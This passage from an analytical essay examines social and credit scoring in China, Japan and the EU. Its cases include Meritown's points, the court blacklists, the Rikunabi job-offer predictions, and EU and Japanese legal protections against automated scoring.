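The city scores come closest to the popular image. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, whose research Stanford SCCEI summarises, studied a city of a million people they call "Meritown". Under its 2019 rules, every adult started with 1,000 points, and officials applied 265 penalties and 124 rewards. The rules penalised people for petitioning the local government, which is legal. People lost 50 points for abusing a family member and could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties, compared with 12% for urban residents.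 They had only 6% of the reward opportunities, while urban residents had 48%. But Meritown published its rules and let people appeal online, so its residents knew far more than X did.

Such schemes were controversial in China too. According to Brussee, the central government made clear in 2019 that cities could not use scores to punish people, and the schemes that survived became little more than loyalty programmes. The city of Rongcheng, which had deducted points for littering and jaywalking, made its score voluntary in 2021 and kept only the rewards. Meritown, however, added a ten-point penalty for not wearing a mask during the Covid pandemic.

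The courts' blacklist is harsher and does not use points. Since 2013, the Supreme People's Court has published the names and partly hidden identity numbers of people who refuse to comply with court rulings. Cao (2026) reports in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* that they cannot buy air tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. In 2018 the government extended travel bans of up to a year to others, including people who had smoked on trains or caused trouble on flights. China's National Public Credit Information Centre reported that the authorities blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets that year. Those figures count attempts, so the number of people was probably much smaller.

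The number of people on the courts' list fell in 2024 and again in 2025. A court official called this a positive signal and credited enforcement and the social credit system. Courts may also be listing fewer of the people who don't pay. The Supreme People's Court (2026) reported 9.4 million enforcement cases for the first nine months of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier, which does not suggest that people have become much more willing to obey rulings.

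Oya warned that nobody could escape a state score by changing provider, and the same is true of the blacklist. It also affects several areas of life at once, as in Yamamoto's virtual slum. But a listed debtor knows why they were listed and usually knows what to do about it. China therefore offers good evidence that exclusion can spread from one area of life to another, but much weaker evidence that secret predictions cause the spread.

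Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, spoke of a "post-social credit era" in The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023). But work on the records has continued. China's State Council reported on a 2025 guideline that calls for a unified system covering every type of entity. In November 2026, People's Daily Online reported that the state planning agency and the central bank had issued a national list of rewards for trustworthy behaviour. The government published a draft social credit law in 2022, but it had not passed by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. A unified set of records would make a single score easier to build, though it is not itself a single score.

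### Repairing a record

Yamamoto asked whether people have a freedom to start life again. China has been writing detailed rules on how to repair a bad credit record. When its planning agency issued trial rules in 2023, it said it did not want penalties to be permanent, according to China Justice Observer (2023). New rules took effect on 1 April 2026. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide for companies by the law firm CMS, describes repair under the new rules as removing negative records from public credit databases.

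The central bank has also offered individuals a one-time amnesty, which gave a fresh start only to those with small debts who could find the money in time. Caixin Global's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025) explains that people could have the record of an overdue debt removed if it was no more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), dated from 2020 to 2025, and they repaid it in full by 31 March 2026.

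Other kinds of repair leave a trace. According to Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* ("No Easy Way to Credit Repair", 2026), true repair never deletes the past and only changes the label from "not repaired" to "repaired". How much this helps depends on who can see the label. A lender who reads "repaired" still learns that something needed repair, which is close to what Yamamoto calls "data stigma". In the *Gyakuten* case, by contrast, the Japanese court protected a man's interest in not having his conviction disclosed at all.

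The financial regulator's blacklist, which began on 1 October 2026, shows both tendencies. It covers serious misconduct such as obtaining loans by fraud. The regulator must warn people before listing them and let them respond, and they can apply to come off the list after a year if they meet three conditions. X had none of these protections. But two commentators quoted in Economic Information Daily's *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台* ("Rules Issued on Lists of Seriously Untrustworthy Entities", 2026) welcome the list partly because its effects spread so widely. Dong Ximiao, chief economist of the consumer finance company Zhaolian, praises the principle that whoever breaks trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere. Lou Feipeng, a researcher at the Postal Savings Bank of China, expects the list to constrain people who work in finance for life.

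A right to repair is also of little use to people who do not know where to apply. Liu Xinhai, a columnist on credit reporting, complains in *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* ("Does Credit China Cure All Credit Problems?", 2026) that even a well-known professor's video on the subject confused public records, bank credit records, court blacklists and ratings on internet platforms. People who make the same mistake may apply to the wrong body or fall for agents who promise to clean their record. In *中国征信下一程* ("The Next Stage for Chinese Credit Reporting", 2026), Liu argues that China has its databases and that the main problem now is whether ordinary people can understand their reports, correct errors and rebuild their credit cheaply. In a 2021 central bank survey that he cites, 85% of respondents knew that a bad record affects loan applications, but it is harder to know how to repair one.

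### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned some of what Yamamoto and Oya feared since February 2025. The ban concerns AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including characteristics that the system only predicts. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), such scoring is illegal if it leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to the person's behaviour or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

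Ordinary credit scoring remains legal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) draws the line between analysing someone's finances to decide on a loan, which is allowed, and combining personal or behavioural data from many contexts that have no obvious bearing on the decision. A score like Zhima's, which includes personal connections, would be close to that line.

The ban would help X in some ways. Employer Y might well break it by marking X down for an old "like", and a bank might well break it by refusing a loan because of a score made for recruiters. But the ban would probably not apply if Y, B and C all bought the same recruitment score, based only on relevant skills, even if they all rejected the same suitable people.

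Fear of China was certainly common when the EU wrote the Act. Brussee quotes alarmed descriptions of Chinese scoring from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, and *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains the ban by comparing the forbidden systems to China's. The first draft, in 2021, also looked like a response to a state system, since its ban covered only "trustworthiness" scores used by public authorities or on their behalf (*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021).

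None of this proves that the drafters were thinking mainly of China, and the idea of a ban also had a more general source. In October 2018 the Public Voice, a project of an American privacy group, called for governments to stop giving people general-purpose scores, and Oya cites this proposal with approval. The final Act also covers private companies, as Nathalie Smuha and other researchers had recommended, according to *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). This brings it closer to Yamamoto's worry about companies than to the popular fear of the Chinese state. China has joined a UN pledge against using AI for social scoring. It could keep that pledge and still run its courts' blacklist, which does not need AI, and a European copy of the list would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason.

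## Japan after the book: its reception, the Rikunabi affair and credit scores

Yamamoto took his warning to the officials who would write Japan's rules on scoring and to the businesses that would use scores. He presented X's story to a ministry study group within weeks of the book's publication. In October 2019 he made his case in a magazine for human-resources managers and in the magazine of the business federation Keidanren. Eight years after publication, Saijō was still recommending the book to students who wanted to work out suitable rules for big data and AI.

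### How the idea spread

The human-resources magazine *Works* (2019) interviewed Yamamoto for an issue on principles for using AI to judge staff and applicants. He calls the picture that a computer builds of someone a "data double", and argues that it never quite matches the person, partly because some revealing information never becomes data, such as colleagues' candid chats about their boss in the office toilets. But he doesn't want to stop employers using AI, because he thinks it could sometimes help them treat people as individuals. Recruiters get tired when they read thousands of application forms, and they apply different standards when several share the work.

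Straight after the interview, Ayumi Yamori of the consulting group Deloitte Tohmatsu explains the "virtual slum" without mentioning Yamamoto. She says people are protected now because lenders, landlords and employers use different standards and hardly ever share their judgments. Someone who can't get a loan can still find a job, which then makes the next loan easier to get. Yamori's team estimated that if AI scores spread widely, between 340 and 540 million people in the G20 countries could fall into a virtual slum. The magazine calls this a hypothesis about a world that relies too much on AI, so the figure doesn't show how many people were being shut out by scores in 2019.

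Yamamoto sometimes made the danger look closer than it was. In Keio University's *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking*, a discussion he chaired in early 2019, he said that people with low scores from China's Zhima Credit could not buy plane tickets, but those travel bans came from official blacklists, which do not depend on a score. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a member of parliament, argued in the same discussion that law normally follows technology, as traffic rules followed the car. Yamamoto replied that the law might then come too late. Mitsuo Wakameda of the electronics company NEC doubted that Japanese people would accept being scored without their knowledge, but he expected demand for services that people choose to use, for instance to prove their skills.

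Yokota's 2019 review covers *AI and the Constitution*, which repeats the virtual slum argument. Some members of her research group thought that impersonal processing might be better than the arbitrary judgment of officials, and that many citizens would prefer a seemingly reliable AI to people they distrust. Yokota answers that some circumstances cannot be put into numbers, and that a system may overlook people who have little data. Other members objected that the volume's picture of public debate, which drew heavily on American examples, did not fit Japan. Three months after the review, the Rikunabi affair gave Japan an example of its own, at least in hiring.

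### The Rikunabi affair

On 1 August 2019 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that Recruit Career, which ran the job site Rikunabi, had been predicting how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. It sold these predictions to employers without the students' proper consent. Shiori Iguchi (2021) describes the method in *AI を活用するマーケティングと消費者のプライバシー問題* ("Marketing with AI and Consumers' Privacy Problems"). Recruit Career divided an employer's applicants from the previous year into those who had stayed in the running or accepted an offer and those who had dropped out. It built an algorithm from the differences in which industries the two groups had read about on Rikunabi and partner sites. The employer then named its current applicants, and Recruit Career scored them by their browsing.

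Large Japanese employers hire most of their graduates in one yearly round, so they have good reason to want to know who might decline an offer. Thirty-eight companies had bought the service. According to Recruit Career, the companies had promised not to accept or reject anyone based on the scores. Students could not check this, and an employer could keep the promise while giving less attention to people it expected to lose.

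Recruit Career closed the service within days. On 26 August the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, issued its first formal recommendation. It found that 7,983 students had not agreed to the company passing on their data, a number that grew as the investigation continued. In December the commission issued a second recommendation, which also covered an earlier version of the service that matched students through browser cookies instead of names. Recruit Career had argued that it could not identify anyone from this data, although it knew that the employers could. The commission condemned this as a way of getting around the purpose of the law, and also gave the employers guidance.

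The labour ministry went further. The Tokyo Labour Bureau issued guidance to Recruit Career in September, and the ministry warned the industry that even students' consent might not be enough, because they may feel forced to give it. It reasoned that a student's position is weaker if employers secretly learn what else the student has been looking at, and that this may discourage students from looking around.

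| | X | Students on Rikunabi |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Whether X suits the employer | Whether the student will drop out or decline an offer |
| Data used | Unknown, perhaps including old social media activity | Browsing on job sites, by industry |
| Algorithm | The same system at several employers | Built separately from each employer's past applicants |
| Effect | Rejection everywhere | Unclear, since employers promised not to reject people on this basis |
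| Outcome | No explanation and no way back | Exposure by a newspaper, closure and action by regulators |

Like X, students on Rikunabi could not challenge a score they did not know about, and it took a newspaper to reveal it. The ministry's concern that students might become afraid to look around also makes X's anxiety over old "likes" seem less far-fetched.

But the Rikunabi scores were unlikely to produce a virtual slum. The students most likely to decline an offer are often those with other offers. A student who reads mainly about banks may look like a poor prospect to a carmaker but a good one to a bank, so the same people would not necessarily score badly everywhere. The risk would be greater if employers treated the score as a measure of enthusiasm, because someone who had researched many industries might lose out at many firms.

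In his Keidanren article, Yamamoto cites the Rikunabi affair as a sign that a score, a "false image" of someone, could circulate independently of that person and unjustly deprive them of opportunities. The affair shows that a Japanese company was secretly scoring job applicants on a large scale, but not that any student lost a job as a result.

### Japanese credit scores

Several Japanese companies were also launching credit scores. J.Score, a joint venture of Mizuho Bank and SoftBank, grew out of the plan for quick personal loans that Yamamoto had listed in 2017. It scored people out of 1,000 based on their answers to questions on topics such as work and lifestyle, and they could add data from their accounts with the parent companies. Yahoo! Score was based on how people used Yahoo! Japan's services, such as its shopping site. LINE Score, from the company behind the messaging app, used people's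 behaviour on LINE services and their answers to a questionnaire. Yamamoto noted that LINE promised not to use the content of messages but gave few other details.

Yahoo! Score provoked the angriest reaction, because Yahoo! Japan scored users unless they opted out. After complaints, the company decided to score only people who agreed, and in August 2020 it closed the service. J.Score and LINE Score scored only people who signed up, and the milder reaction to them fits Wakameda's view that Japanese users would care whether they had asked to be scored.

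Yamamoto's Keidanren article begins with the benefits of such scores. Lenders usually rely on a person's financial history, so young people and members of minorities may be unable to borrow because they have none. A score based on other behaviour can help some of them get a loan. Scores might also reward effort more fairly and make it safer to deal with strangers online.

He then describes four harms and links them all to secrecy. First, someone else may use a person's account and affect their score, and the person has no chance to check. Second, people who do not know what counts towards their score may avoid harmless behaviour and conform to whatever conventional morality or the company seems to favour. Third, biased data or proxy variables can carry existing discrimination into the score and entrench it. Finally, Yamamoto warns that if many organisations use the scores, a new order of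 fixed ranks could emerge, with the virtual slum as its lowest level.

Openness would not solve all four problems. Someone who could inspect the data would soon notice a brother's purchases in it, and an auditor could look for proxies. But publishing the criteria might increase the pressure to conform, because people would then know what the company rewards. Every lender could also still reject the same person.

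A later score illustrates this better than the three Yamamoto discussed. In November 2024 the credit bureau CIC began offering "Credit Guidance", which turns people's credit records into a number (Takano, Bain and colleagues, *Utilization of AI Profiling in Talent Evaluation*, 2026). People can see their own score and the main reasons for it, so it is much more open than the one bank D used to refuse X. But CIC also supplies the score to its member lenders. If they all relied on it heavily, they could all wrongly refuse the same people, as in the five-firm example.

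### Yamamoto's remedies and European law

Yamamoto wants limits on what goes into a score and rights for the people who are scored. In his ministry slides, he proposes that policymakers decide what information a system "must not look at" and weigh constitutional values against accuracy. He also raises the idea of "algorithmic affirmative action". He favours rights to know the reasons for a decision, to contest it and to have a human involved.

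His main model is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he examines in his 2017 ministry paper. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Standard examples are the automatic rejection of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but in both cases the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

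The GDPR also requires meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Yamamoto cites an example from European guidance, in which an insurer that sets premiums by driving style shows customers how habits such as late braking raise their premiums and how to improve. X needed similar advice about job applications.

Under the guidance, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "reject" after the computer has decided. The person must have the power and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

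Some Japanese employers already have people check rejections. Takano and colleagues report that at SoftBank and Sapporo Breweries, AI passes application forms that meet a set standard, and staff read all the others before making a final decision. SoftBank, which announced its use of AI in May 2017, was one of Yamamoto's examples, but this method is much gentler than the one Y used on X.

How much gentler this is depends on how staff review the applicants the AI fails. Suppose 100 suitable people apply and the AI passes 70 of them. If staff read the other 30 applications with an open mind and wrongly reject one in ten, only three suitable people are rejected. If they simply follow the AI's result, all 30 are rejected. Staff may find it hard to keep an open mind when they know the AI has already failed every form they read.

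Article 22 also left unclear whether it covers a company that only sells scores, since that company can say that the bank makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A woman who could not get a loan had asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score, and it refused to reveal how it weighted the information it used. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

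In February 2025 the court ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might help to say how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

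Under these rulings, Y could not have ended the matter just by citing trade secrets if its decision was fully automated or relied heavily on the score. A useful explanation may still be hard to produce. Satoshi Hara, a computer scientist at Osaka University, told *Works* in 2019 that existing methods could show which data had influenced a result, but that only a human could explain a bad result well enough to satisfy the person affected.

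### What Japan has adopted

In 2017 Yamamoto compared Japan's privacy law to a castle with carefully built outer defences and an empty keep. The law restricted how companies could pass on personal data, but it did not directly regulate profiling, which he thought those restrictions were largely meant to prevent. A 2014 government outline had left profiling for further study, and the amended law did not mention it. He considered Japan's first rule on profiling to be part of a 2017 broadcasting guideline, under which businesses should take care not to infer sensitive information from what people watched.

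Parliament strengthened the law on personal information in 2020, partly because of the Rikunabi affair. The amendments, in force since April 2022, require a company to confirm that people have consented before it passes on data, such as cookie-based browsing histories, that it expects the recipient to link to identifiable individuals. This closes the route that Recruit Career had used. The amendments also forbid uses of personal information that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts, and make it easier for people to demand that a company stop using their data. The regulator's guidelines tell companies to disclose when they analyse people's behaviour or interests. But X would still have no general right to the reasons for a score or to a human review.

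Employment law gives X more specific protection. Labour ministry guidelines generally forbid recruiters to collect information about applicants' beliefs, so Y might well break them by marking X down for a friendship with an activist. But X would have to find out that Y had done this before being able to challenge it.

The AI Promotion Act, which Global Law Experts' *Japan 2026* dates to 28 May 2025, does little for people in X's position. It allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give guidance, but it sets no penalties and gives people no right to challenge a score.

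Parliament amended the privacy law again on 10 July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) describes the change as easing the use of personal data for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) highlights new fines and new rules on children's data and biometrics. The government promulgated the amendments on 17 July. According to Masayuki Watanabe's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* ("Promulgation of the 2026 Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act") (2026), some penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027, and most of the remaining provisions must take effect within two years of promulgation.

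In an earlier newsletter on the amendments' passage, Watanabe explains that companies will be able to share even named medical histories without consent if the recipient uses them only to produce statistics or for comparable AI development. The exemption does not cover scoring individuals, and a company that diverts the data to lending or selection decisions may face a fine. But this limit does not stop a company from scoring people with data it obtained in the ordinary way.

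The fines are the first under this law. They can be imposed for illegally passing on personal data, as Recruit Career did, but not for poor security. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) ("Professor Katsuya Uga on the 2026 Amendments"), Uga welcomes the stronger enforcement. He says the old threshold for orders was so high that the regulator had issued only one emergency order in 20 years. Parliament put off a system that would let organisations sue on behalf of the people affected. It could have helped people like X, who may not know enough about a score to bring a case alone.

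Parliament also left out specific rules on profiling. Committees in both houses noted reports that companies can infer sensitive facts, such as beliefs, from people's browsing and purchases, and asked the government to keep studying how to regulate this. The government had promised to study profiling further in its 2014 outline, three years before Yamamoto published his book.
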